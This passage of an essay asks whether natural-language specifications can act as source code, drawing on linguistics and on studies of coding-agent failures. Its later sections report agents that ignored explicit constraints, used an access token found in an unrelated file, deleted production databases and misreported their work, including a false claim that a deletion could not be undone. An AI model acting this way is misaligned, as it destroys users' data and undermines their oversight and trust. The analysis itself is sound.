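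The proof is far longer than either text. Including libraries and generated parts, it came to 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports that this would fill 3,500 printed pages and that the proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines by 2015. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports more than a million lines, after the project had added features, hardware platforms and proofs of further properties. A short specification therefore doesn't make it easy to prove that a program meets it.

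The seL4 kernel is also a favourable example because the team designed it to be simple enough to verify and moved as much as possible out of it, including nearly all device drivers.

### If a dependable translator exists

A defender of the slogan can restate it so that the billion-bit string and the seL4 figures don't refute it. Suppose a translator reliably turns a text into the right program, and anyone who wants a change edits the text and runs the translator again without reading its output. They use the text just as a C programmer uses C, so the text is source code for that translator, whether or not it states a method. By this standard, Fuchs's one-statement sorting specification is source code, because his logic language runs it.

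The seL4 project also has a small example of a specification that serves as source code. Kernel programmers often pack several values into one machine word, and the team didn't trust the GCC compiler to handle this predictably. Klein and colleagues therefore wrote a tool that takes a specification of the layout and generates the C code, along with a proof that the code is correct.

Wayne cites program synthesis, the automatic generation of programs from specifications, as evidence that programs and specifications were distinct even before language models. But a synthesiser is a translator, so his example fits the restated slogan just as well. He is right that a specification needn't contain the method. Whether to call such a specification code is partly a choice of words, but the choice matters in practice because people have to write, test and maintain source code.

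A translator also limits how much shorter the text can be than the shortest program for the job. The translator and the text together form a program, so the difference is at most the size of the translator plus a small constant. This limit matters for a compact translator but hardly matters for a language model, because a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A ten-word request to such a model could correspond to a very long program, provided the model already contains what the request leaves out.

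Exact translation can take an extremely long time. Temporal logic is a notation for conditions over time, such as "the printer eventually serves every request and never serves two at once". In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed how to construct a program that satisfies such a formula, whenever one exists, for systems that keep responding to inputs from a finite range. In the worst case, the time their method needs is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. If a formula of length n took 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, one of length 4 would need 65,536 steps, one of length 5 about 4.3 billion, and one of length 10 a number of steps with 309 digits.

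A language model avoids this difficulty by producing a likely program instead of searching for one that provably satisfies the text. It may produce a different program each time, which does no harm if the specifier would accept all of them. The more serious difference from a compiler is that anyone can check a C compiler's disputed output against the published C standard, while English has no such standard. If a model interprets "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy of each duplicated item, only the specifier can say whether that was wrong, and only after noticing it.

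Small error rates also add up in long texts. Suppose a document contains 200 decisions that the specifier cares about, and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all 200 right in 13% of attempts. At 99.9%, this rises to 82%. Real errors aren't independent and tests catch some of them, but the arithmetic explains how a model can reliably translate "sort this list" into code but not a long requirements document. Better models will handle longer documents reliably. A new model may also choose different defaults, so a text that worked as source code for the old model may need revision. If a team keeps the generated program and edits that from then on, its source code is the program rather than the text that requested it.

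### Arbitrary rules

Even a perfect translator can't supply a decision that doesn't follow from anything it knows. Sorting has a tiny specification because the same two conditions cover lists of every length, but much business software can't be reduced to so few conditions. Suppose a delivery company ships to 40 countries and has assigned each one to one of eight price bands, for reasons that include old contracts and a guess someone made in 2011. There are 8⁴⁰ = 2¹²⁰ possible tariffs. By the same counting as before, there are only 2¹²⁰ − 1 descriptions shorter than 120 bits, so no notation can give every tariff a description that short. Fewer than one tariff in a thousand can have a description of 109 bits or less.

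This holds for English, for Python and for any language model whose training didn't include the tariff. If the bands followed distance, one formula and a map would replace the table. Real tariffs usually have some pattern, but every exception to it needs its own entry. The specifier can shorten the specification by writing "use the tariff in the finance department's spreadsheet", but then the implementer needs the spreadsheet.

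Such tables look much the same in a specification and in a program, which is why business requirements so often resemble code. The whole specification can still be shorter than the program. Besides applying its tariff, the delivery company's software has to store orders, check passwords and send receipts. That may take thousands of lines of code but very few decisions specific to this company, because many other programs do the same things. The minimum length of the specification depends on how many arbitrary decisions the specifier cares about and how much of the rest the implementer already knows.

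User interfaces are a middle case. Fuchs noted that they often account for a large share of what a program does and that specification writers have to describe them in great detail. He thought ready-made defaults could remove some of this work if writers could accept, adjust or replace them.

Fuchs was more doubtful about relying on unstated knowledge in general. Hayes and Jones had specified an approximate square root using the real numbers, and a programmer could implement it only if they already knew the theory of real numbers. Fuchs accepted this for a well-defined branch of mathematics, but warned that in less orderly fields each person on a project may have different ideas about what the document leaves out.

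## How can one sentence be enough?

Fuchs feared that people on the same project would fill the gaps in a document differently. In conversation, people fill such gaps constantly and mostly agree on the result. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gives the example of a driver beside his stranded car who tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say whether the garage is open or sells petrol, but the driver assumes that both are at least likely, because otherwise the remark would be useless to him.

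Grice calls what a speaker conveys in this way, without saying it, an implicature. It depends on cooperation. People expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the purpose requires. Grice compares this to mending a car together, where someone who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six.

A hearer works out an implicature from the ordinary meaning of the words, the expectation of cooperation, the context and other background knowledge. Grice adds that both parties must have all of this available, and must know or assume that they both do. A specifier who relies on a fact that only they know breaks this condition, usually without noticing, because the sentence still seems clear to them.

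Suppose someone tells a colleague, "Some subscribers got the newsletter twice. Remove duplicates." The colleague will keep one copy of each address, since removing every copy would leave those subscribers with no newsletter. If the message is "Anyone who entered the prize draw twice is disqualified. Remove duplicates," the colleague will remove every entry from those people. The instruction is the same in both cases, and neither message states whether to keep one copy or none.

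But implicatures are often vague. In another of Grice's examples, someone says that a friend who works at a bank likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. This might imply that the friend is easily tempted, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice accepts that the list of possible explanations may be open-ended, and that what the speaker implied is then indeterminate. A listener can leave the meaning unsettled, but a programmer has to choose one behaviour for the program.

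### Common ground and its repair

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and know they share. People in conversation update it by checking that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. This is similar to Wayne's standard for a sufficient specification, and both standards depend on the purpose. For example, a runner and a surveyor need to know the length of a mile with different degrees of precision.

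Clark and Brennan quote a recorded conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that he hadn't succeeded in asking his question until she showed that she understood it. People look for positive evidence that they've been understood and don't just wait for signs that they haven't. A nod or an "uh huh" provides some evidence, and a reply that fits provides more. If the reply doesn't fit, the speaker can see the misunderstanding and repair it.

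A coding agent's message that it has finished is like an "uh huh". The code itself is the fuller reply, and a user who examined it or ran it on the right input would discover a misreading of the instructions.

Speakers also work on their descriptions together. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied pairs of students separated by a screen, each with the same 12 abstract figures on cards. One student had to get the other to put the cards in a particular order. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that in conversation a speaker offers a phrase, and the two people then correct, expand or replace it until both accept it. They criticise the "literary model", in which a speaker composes a description as if for a distant reader and takes sole responsibility for it.

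Clark and Brennan say that people try to minimise the total effort of both parties, so a speaker may offer a rough phrase and let the listener help, because composing a perfect one would take longer. Dijkstra warned that a move to natural language could increase the work on both sides of the interface. That can happen, but he was considering a machine that carried out nonsensical instructions without detecting the problem. With a partner who helps to repair a poor description, both sides may do less work. Gonzalez's argument about SPEC.md also fits the literary model, as does SPEC.md itself, because OpenAI published it for strangers to give to their own agents.

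How easily people can repair a misunderstanding depends on the medium. Face to face, they can see what the other is looking at and interrupt mid-word. Email and letters allow neither, though the writer can revise the message and the reader can reread it. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* adds that people who write to each other tend to write more before checking that the other has understood. An exchange with a coding agent is faster than email, but the agent may produce a whole program before the user sees any evidence of how it understood the first sentence.

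People who write specifications are also poor judges of what they have left out. *Contributing to Discourse* draws on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's point that speakers assume their audience takes for granted everything they themselves take for granted. In practice, these assumptions differ between the people in a conversation, though usually not too drastically.

### What a program's authors know

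Programmers who work on the same software for years build up a great deal of common ground. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, describes a group, A, that had written a compiler. A second group, B, wanted to extend the language slightly and write a compiler for a different computer. Group A gave them the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that ignored what the compiler could already do and would have ruined its structure. Group A saw the problem instantly each time and suggested a simple solution within the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

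Naur concluded that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and that the documents are secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which people who have a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to fit in a change. Naur called a program dead when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running.

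He also argued that nobody could write the theory down, even in principle. To make a change well, a programmer has to notice that a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought people can't reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than they can reduce resemblances between faces, tunes or the tastes of wines. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had similarly observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. We recognise a familiar face, for example, without being able to say how. He called such knowledge tacit. A specifier may have it too, and reject a cluttered screen on sight without being able to state a rule for what counts as clutter.

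Naur's cases don't establish this strong claim. Group A's documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked, so group B had failed to absorb what was already written. The same problem arose in his other case, a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. Programmers at the sites using it often ran into difficulties, which the producer's programmers traced to a poor understanding of the existing documentation. Nobody tested whether better documents would have helped. Both cases do show that programmers can be given a complete text and still not understand it.

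Naur's argument about rules also applies less to language models than it might seem to, because a model learns from examples, as people learn faces, and may pick up resemblances that nobody has stated as rules. But the argument still implies a limit on what a specifier can put into an instruction, and it concerns the theory of one particular program, which a model can't have learned from other people's software.

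He noted that programmers can often make a change in many ways that all produce the correct behaviour, but only some of them fit the theory of the program. A one-sentence request to add a discount to an invoice may therefore produce code that passes every test but that the program's maintainers would reject.

### Counting what the sentence leaves out

We can roughly measure the information an instruction lacks. Let *p* be the probability that the implementer, given the instruction and the context, picks the intended program or one the specifier would accept just as readily. The missing information is then −log₂ *p* bits. It is zero if the implementer is certain to get the program right, and each halving of *p* adds one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely.

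The remove-duplicates request leaves open, among other things, whether to keep one copy or drop them all, whether to keep the original order, whether to return a new list or alter the old one, and whether to return a list or a set. An implementer who tossed a coin for each of these four choices would get them all right once in 16 attempts on average, so the instruction is missing four bits of information. An implementer whose defaults are each right 90% of the time would get all four right in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cases. For that implementer, the same instruction is missing only about 0.6 bits, because shared context supplies the other 3.4.

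| Open yes/no choices | Each default is right | All are right | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1 in 16 | 4 bits |
| 4 | 90% | 66% | 0.6 bits |
| 40 | 50% | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 40 bits |
| 40 | 90% | 1.5% | 6.1 bits |
| 40 | 99% | 67% | 0.6 bits |

With ten times as many choices, the implementer has to make a tenth as many errors per choice to keep the same odds.

This measure counts only what the implementer can't already predict, whereas Kolmogorov complexity counts every bit of the shortest program. The measure therefore depends on who is asking and who is implementing. If nine users in ten want their lists in the original order and a model always preserves it, the tenth user gets the wrong result no matter how many times they run the same request.

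The figures for several choices assume that the choices are independent, meaning that getting one right doesn't change the chance of getting the others right. Real choices are often related. Suppose nine requests in ten are ordinary, and in those each default is right 99% of the time. The tenth comes from an unusual project, where each default is right only 9% of the time. Each default is still right 90% of the time overall. But the chance of getting all forty choices right is about 60%, compared with 1.5% for independent choices, because the errors are concentrated in the unusual projects.

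Without assuming anything about how the choices are related, we can only give limits on how often all of them are right. For four defaults that are each right 90% of the time, the range is 60% to 90%. For forty, it is 0% to 90%. The average number of wrong choices among the forty is four, however they are related.

When choices are related, one fact can settle many of them. If a specifier mentions that a script will run once, on one laptop, the implementer can infer that speed, error messages, security and future maintenance matter little. If the specifier says instead that the code moves customers' money, most of these matter much more.

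### What a coding model shares with its user

A coding model has learned public conventions better than most programmers have, including the usual ways to write a date, name a function or report a failed connection. It has also learned thousands of libraries. As an agent, it can also read the project's repository, usually including the change history. If every other function in the project returns a new list, the agent can write the next one the same way without being told. Some teams also add a file of standing instructions for agents.

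Programmers relied on unwritten assumptions long before AI. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that they use other people's libraries on the strength of a short description and a few function signatures, without reading the code. Before AI, the programmer guessed how the library behaved, whereas now the machine guesses what the human wants, and the essay calls this the same problem inverted. But the machine's guess is harder to check, because a programmer who is unsure what a library does with an empty list can run it and find out, while an agent can't find out what its user wants by running code.

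The agent also lacks whatever the team decided in conversation and never recorded. Suppose a company's software waits two seconds before sending each order to a warehouse. An agent asked to speed up ordering will find the pause and may well delete it. The programmer who added it remembers that the warehouse's system loses orders that arrive too close together, and that the company once spent a weekend recovering them. Another colleague knows that the largest customer would accept slower ordering but would leave over one lost order. The repository contains the pause, but perhaps not the reason for it or what the customer cares about.

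A colleague who was there that weekend would probably mention it. An agent without that information may write just as confidently as one that has it, so the user can't easily tell whether a default is based on the project or is a guess.

### Six agents and one vague contract

*Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Texas, reports an exercise in which six agents each built a rate limiter, which limits how many requests a client can make. They used a standard design called a token bucket. Each client has a supply of tokens that refills steadily up to a fixed capacity, and each request uses some of them. With a capacity of 5 and a refill of one token per second, a client that starts with 5 tokens and uses 3 has 2 left, and three seconds later has 5 again.

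The agents received a short paragraph describing this, along with the signature of the function to write. Five used Anthropic's models (two Haiku, two Sonnet and one Opus), and the sixth used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All six programs then handled the same sequence of 22 events. The contract didn't specify what to do with unusual costs. The slides compare the results with the behaviour the exercise required.

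| Unspecified input | What the six programs did | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A request that costs 0 tokens | All six allowed it, with no effect | Reject it as invalid |
| A request that costs −1 | Five allowed it, and four raised the balance above capacity | Reject it as invalid |
| A request that costs 10 when capacity is 5 | Five gave a finite time after which to retry | Deny it and say that retrying can never work |

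The programs that let the balance exceed capacity followed the contract. Under it, a program had to allow a request if the client had at least as many tokens as the request required, and then subtract that number from the balance. If a client has 5 tokens and a request requires −1, the program allows it because 5 is greater than −1, and subtracting −1 raises the balance to 6.

The bucket never holds more than 5 tokens, so a request that costs 10 can't succeed. But a program can still calculate that the client is 5 tokens short and should try again in five seconds. The client will be 5 tokens short then too, so software that follows this answer will keep retrying.

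The slides conclude that shared conventions made the programs agree, but that agreement did not define correctness. All six programs treat a cost of zero the same way, so comparing them on that case would not reveal that there was a decision to make. Agreement shows that the implementers made similar guesses, not that they guessed what the specifier wanted. The models also learned from much of the same public code, and one company trained five of the six, so they can't count as six independent opinions.

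Not every wrong answer came from a lack of context. Allowing a request for zero tokens is a reasonable policy that only the specifier can rule out. But a careful reader could have worked out from the contract that a request for 10 tokens would never fit into a bucket of 5, so those five programs reflect poor reasoning as well as a vague contract. The slides present three inputs and no overall error rate, so the exercise shows that agents can agree on the wrong answer but not how often they do.

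### Requirements nobody stated

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. The three tasks were explaining a piece of code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each had 20 plausible requirements, such as "mention any visa requirements" for travel advice. About a third came from prompts that developers had published. GPT-4o proposed the rest by brainstorming and studying other models' mistakes, and human annotators picked out the important ones.

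Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, in rotation, so the researchers could compare how often a model met the same requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. They checked the outputs with either a short program or another language model. On a sample, the checking model's results matched human judgments 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Leaving a requirement out reduced the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, met unstated requirements in 44.7% of cases, about a fifth more often than Meta's smaller Llama 3.3.

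Success depended heavily on the kind of requirement. The success rate was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for those that apply only in some situations, such as a warning about the weather. The second figure is probably too high, because the checking model was told to count a requirement as met whenever it didn't apply. Developers weren't good at judging what they needed to write, since the models met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts without being told.

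Yang and colleagues also found that these guesses were unstable. When the other requirements stated in the prompt changed, results for unstated requirements varied more than twice as much as results for stated ones. With a new version of the same model, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the share for stated ones. After a minor update, for example, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write product descriptions that readers could skim.

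This matters most to a team that treats its text as source code and regenerates the program with each new model.

Stating every requirement can fill the gaps in a prompt, but the models followed requirements less reliably when given many at once. When a prompt stated a single requirement, they met it 98.7% of the time. When it stated 19 together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but many that the models met less often had no obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 81.3% on the request to use analogies and examples when explaining code. If a model met each of 19 requirements independently, it would meet all of them in 78% of its answers at a 98.7% success rate per requirement, but in fewer than 5% at 85%.

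The researchers got better results by choosing which requirements to state. One of their methods searched for the best subset and left out many that the model already followed. It improved results by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably handle long lists better. None of the main tasks involved writing code, though the study's methods also improved a prompt for building websites with a coding agent. The source of the requirements matters more for the question of shared context. A language model proposed about two thirds of them, so a well-informed stranger could have thought of those too. The study therefore measures how well models guess widely shared expectations, not requirements like the two-second pause, which nobody outside the company could guess.

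### Context that takes time to acquire

Even widely known conventions depend on the situation. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, Edward Yang imagines asking an agent for a command-line calculator. Most people would be baffled if it added automated tests, crash reports and usage tracking. But leaving out the tests would be negligent if the calculator were meant for public release, and crash reports and usage tracking make sense for some networked programs. He thinks an important part of a senior engineer's job is to judge which of these a project needs when nobody has asked for them, whereas a helpful assistant's first duty is to follow the instruction.

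Telling the model to act like a senior engineer doesn't solve this, because even a senior engineer who has just joined a large company reads code, talks to people and does small tasks before starting on anything big. ezyang considers three ways for a model to gain the same knowledge. Someone could write it all down, but would have to start again for every project. The model could learn how to gather context for itself, though it might then need to interview people. Or it could keep learning on the job as an employee does, though some lessons would have to wait for events such as the release of a feature.

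He expects the nature of progress to change once a model needs more context than the surrounding software can provide on the fly, so he doubts that the length of tasks models can manage will keep growing at the pace measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Success on set tasks may not be the best test of this forecast. A set task has to come with enough information for someone to judge the result, while an engineer at work often has to find out first what a good result would be.

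## What goes wrong in real work with coding agents?

In ordinary work, developers rarely state a whole task up front, and they often change direction after seeing what the agent has built. Benchmarks with fixed tasks don't capture this, so *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. About three fifths of the sessions took place in a code editor and the rest in a terminal. The developers all used one of two tools that save conversations with coding agents, and chose to publish the records.

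Tang and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer objects or corrects something. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each whole session to find these breakdowns, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. For each breakdown, the model wrote a short description and quoted the supporting messages.

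This first pass was unreliable. The researchers checked 100 of its records by hand and found that the model sometimes flagged behaviour as a problem when the developer hadn't complained. It also attributed failures to agents without enough evidence in the log, such as not making an edit that may have been made outside the chat. GPT-5.4 therefore made a second pass to check whether the quotations supported each claim, and kept 16,118 of 29,896 records. Two human experts reviewed 200 of those and judged 93% genuine.

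| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | Built infinite scroll when the developer expected separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Declared ten of ten tasks complete just before the feature failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
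| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Blamed old settings for errors in the project's own files |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changed a slide's format when asked why it looked that way |
| Botched a command | 2.87% | Used one command shell's syntax in another |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to several categories. The two largest categories need different remedies, because adding detail can improve an incomplete instruction but may not help when the agent ignores a clear one.

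### A gap in the request

A developer working on a web page of trending memes asked the agent, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed, mentioned that it would make the page scrollable, and built infinite scroll, which loads more memes as the reader scrolls down. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent answered that the page already had pagination and there was no need to navigate manually.

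Both designs fetch the memes in batches, and programmers call both "pagination", so the agent's program satisfied the request. The developer had apparently expected something to click on. Adding "with next and previous buttons" would have ruled out infinite scroll, but the developer probably didn't know there was anything to rule out. The word "scrollable" was a warning, but it's easy to overlook in a message that otherwise agrees to the request.

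GPT-5.4 attributed 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes, or about 12% of all episodes, to an underspecified instruction. In an episode with a different cause, a developer asked why slide 2 was in landscape format. The agent treated the question as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted every slide in landscape. In Grice's terms, the agent inferred an implicature from what was only a question. The agent could have avoided the mistake by answering the question first, though a longer description of the slides would also have helped.

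### An instruction the agent didn't follow

Another developer asked for a minimal database change that would let one column hold empty values, which takes a single command in many database systems. The agent expanded the job into a full migration workflow, which teams use to apply database changes in a controlled way. Such a workflow is often sensible, but it was more than this developer wanted. Stricter wording, such as "one command and no new files", might have worked better, though the agent had already disregarded the limit it was given.

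In other episodes, agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required. Some continued after repeated complaints.

GPT-5.4 attributed 73.68% of the constraint violations, or about 28% of all episodes, to a failure to follow instructions. But Tang and colleagues use this category only when the instruction was clear, the agent didn't follow it, and nothing more specific, such as ambiguity or forgotten context, explains why. The label therefore doesn't explain why the agent failed. The agent may have had too many instructions to follow at once, a problem that Yang and colleagues measured, or some other difficulty that isn't visible in the log.

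The model attributed 4.91% of the violations to a more specific cause: the agent's defaults, which normally fill gaps in an instruction, overrode part of what the developer had said. For example, one developer asked for a minimal script to process data that had already passed its checks, but the agent added checks for unusual cases. Another agent refused to use an available language model because the agent's own knowledge was out of date.

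The two kinds of error are sometimes hard to tell apart, even in the study's own examples. One developer wanted to let people log in without passwords. The site kept its accounts in a "user pool" on Amazon's Cognito service, and the developer managed the pool with Terraform, a tool that creates, changes and destroys cloud infrastructure to match a written description. The agent's change to the description replaced the pool and, according to the developer, destroyed existing users' data. After the developer complained furiously, the agent's next change would have deleted the pool again.

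GPT-5.4 labelled this episode a violation of an explicit constraint, but wrote that the constraint "should have been inferred once user data loss became visible". The requirement to keep the users' accounts was at most implied before the first deletion, and became explicit only with the complaint. So some of the 38.33% may involve limits that developers hadn't stated when the trouble began, though we can't tell how many from a single example.

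### How much could a better instruction prevent?

Across all categories, GPT-5.4 attributed 15.36% of episodes to an underspecified instruction and couldn't determine the cause of another 26.85%. The share involving a gap in the instruction would therefore be between about 15% and 42%, depending on how many of the undetermined episodes had one. Clearer instructions might also prevent some episodes with other causes, for example by telling an agent to explain a problem without changing anything.

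The labels are rough. Tang and colleagues compared them with human judgments on 100 episodes, and the model's accuracy on causes was 72%. The human experts also found causes difficult, and their labels matched exactly in only 65% of cases before they discussed them. When the researchers reran the process on 500 sessions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found 362 episodes and GPT-5.4 found 340, with a similar mix of categories. But when both models labelled the same episodes, they agreed on the cause only 60% of the time.

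A more serious limit is that the method finds only the problems developers complained about. It misses cases where a developer silently rejects the result, fixes the code by hand, or never notices the problem. Developers can easily see when an agent has changed a file they told it to leave alone, but they may not discover for months what it chose on a question they never considered, such as whether to preserve the order of a list. The logs therefore probably understate errors caused by gaps in instructions more than they understate violations of explicit instructions.

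### Costs and trends

In 90.50% of the recorded episodes, the developer lost only time and some trust in the agent. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to undo, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to undo. These included rewriting a project's history, which deleted unsaved work, and publishing a release without confirmation. The count of 11 is uncertain because the model was least accurate at judging severity (0.64).

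In the 1,504 episodes where the log records how the problem was resolved, the agent fixed it after the developer objected in 91.49% and corrected itself in only 2.99%. An agent that fixes an error before anyone complains usually doesn't produce an episode, so the 2.99% doesn't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes.

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes fell by about eight per thousand developer messages each month. The share involving faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach shrank, while the share involving constraint violations and misreporting grew. That growth doesn't show that agents became more disobedient, because episodes became less frequent overall. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than following a developer's rules or reporting honestly, because working code is easier to measure with tests.

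The share of misread intent also fell overall, but it showed no clear trend within either editor or terminal sessions. The fall probably reflects the growing number of terminal sessions, where misread intent is a little less common. Constraint violations made up 49.49% of episodes in terminal sessions, compared with 32.26% in editor sessions, and underspecified instructions accounted for 11.15%, compared with 17.65%. Developers tend to delegate larger tasks in the terminal, but they also use different agents there, so we can't tell from the study which difference matters.

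### Code that never reaches the project

Another way to look for problems is to see what developers keep. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a growing collection of sessions. By September 2026, it had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. Tang and colleagues took about a quarter of their sessions from an earlier release, so the two studies aren't independent.

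For each session they could match clearly to saved code, Baumann and colleagues replayed the agent's edits in order and recorded which lines it had written. They compared these lines with the next commit, the version the developer saved to the project's history. In the September release, 59.4% of the lines agents wrote survived into a commit. Developers deleted 29.8%, and agents or developers rewrote most of the remaining 10.8%.

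In the April release, the figure was 44.3%. Agents may have improved since then, but part of the increase could come from different developers and tools. Between the releases, the number of repositories more than tripled, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to about 69%.

A developer may delete a line for reasons other than a misunderstanding, such as having wanted it only to track down a bug or changing their mind after seeing the result. The figure also leaves out the worst sessions, because a developer who abandons all of the agent's work doesn't commit the log either. Lines that developers keep may still be wrong. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, developers kept 65.0% of its lines, which could mean that the code was better or that they checked it less carefully.

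Commits from those sessions introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per thousand lines, according to an automatic scanner, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the committed code. The two groups may have been building different things, so the agents may not account for the whole difference. But security is a good example of a requirement that developers seldom state and can't check by trying out the program, since a page with a dangerous flaw may look and behave exactly as they wanted.

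In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, about 46% of developers' messages corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Tang and colleagues found only about five episodes per hundred turns in their terminal sessions. Much of this ninefold gap comes from the definitions. Baumann and colleagues count a message that supplies missing information as pushback, while Tang and colleagues told their model to record only breakdowns that materially impeded the developer. Much of the pushback may be the rounds of feedback that Brooker regards as a normal part of programming. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each session's success out of 100, 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. Still, developers supply many corrections, while agents ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

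### Replit and the code freeze

Deleted databases are rare in these logs, but individual cases show more clearly what information the agent had. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was using Replit, a development platform with its own coding agent, to build an app for a database of business contacts. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted the live database.

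He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He had also declared a freeze on changes. Screenshots he posted show a further instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

Lemkin had stated the limit in more than one form. Tom's Hardware reports that he called the freeze a "code and action freeze" when he confronted the agent. Even if a code freeze protects only code and not data, the instruction to show all proposed changes would cover a deletion. It's hard to see what he could have added to the specification that would have prevented it.

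The agent also told him that the deletion couldn't be undone. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and Replit did recover the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent said it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action.

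### PocketOS and the forgotten token

The deletion at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, is harder to classify. It happened on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. He says that when the agent ran into a problem with login credentials, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, to solve it.

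To do this, it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single command, and Railway deleted the volume and its backups in nine seconds. The volume contained the production database that the rental businesses were using.

Crane says the agent broke explicit safety rules. In its explanation afterwards, the agent cited one rule against guessing and another against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. The second rule doesn't literally apply, because deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. But its purpose clearly extends to an even more destructive action, so the limit was at least implied. The rule against guessing applies, but an agent can follow it only if it recognises that it is guessing. This agent said it had assumed that the deletion would affect only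 the staging environment.

Crane had created the token to manage the company's web addresses and didn't know that it could delete volumes, so he had no reason to write a rule about it. He complains that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but admits that the steps for creating a token didn't make that option obvious.

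When Crane wrote his account, his most recent usable backup was three months old, and his customers were serving people whose reservations had disappeared. Railway later recovered the database. It also changed its system so that deletions through this route become final only after 48 hours, as they already did on its website. The delay protects customers whether an agent disobeys a rule or was never given one. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* cautions that some details of the incident come from the chatbot. That caution applies more to the chatbot's stated reasons than to the deletion, which Railway confirms.

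### When the agent doesn't know what is real

In early 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live system of DataTalks.Club, a course platform he runs, while Claude Code was helping him move another website to Amazon's cloud. He planned to have the two sites share infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude had advised against this, but Grigorev thought keeping them separate wasn't worth the trouble.

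Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent ran a Terraform command that erased the course platform, including its database, instead of removing only the duplicates. Grigorev later recovered the database, as he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata).

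He obviously wanted to keep the platform, but he seems not to have considered that a cleanup of duplicates could destroy it. Even if he had written "never delete anything that belongs to DataTalks.Club", the agent would still have needed an accurate record of what belonged to it. The same problem has occurred with a newer model. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. A rule against deleting production data doesn't help when the agent has mistaken that data for test data.

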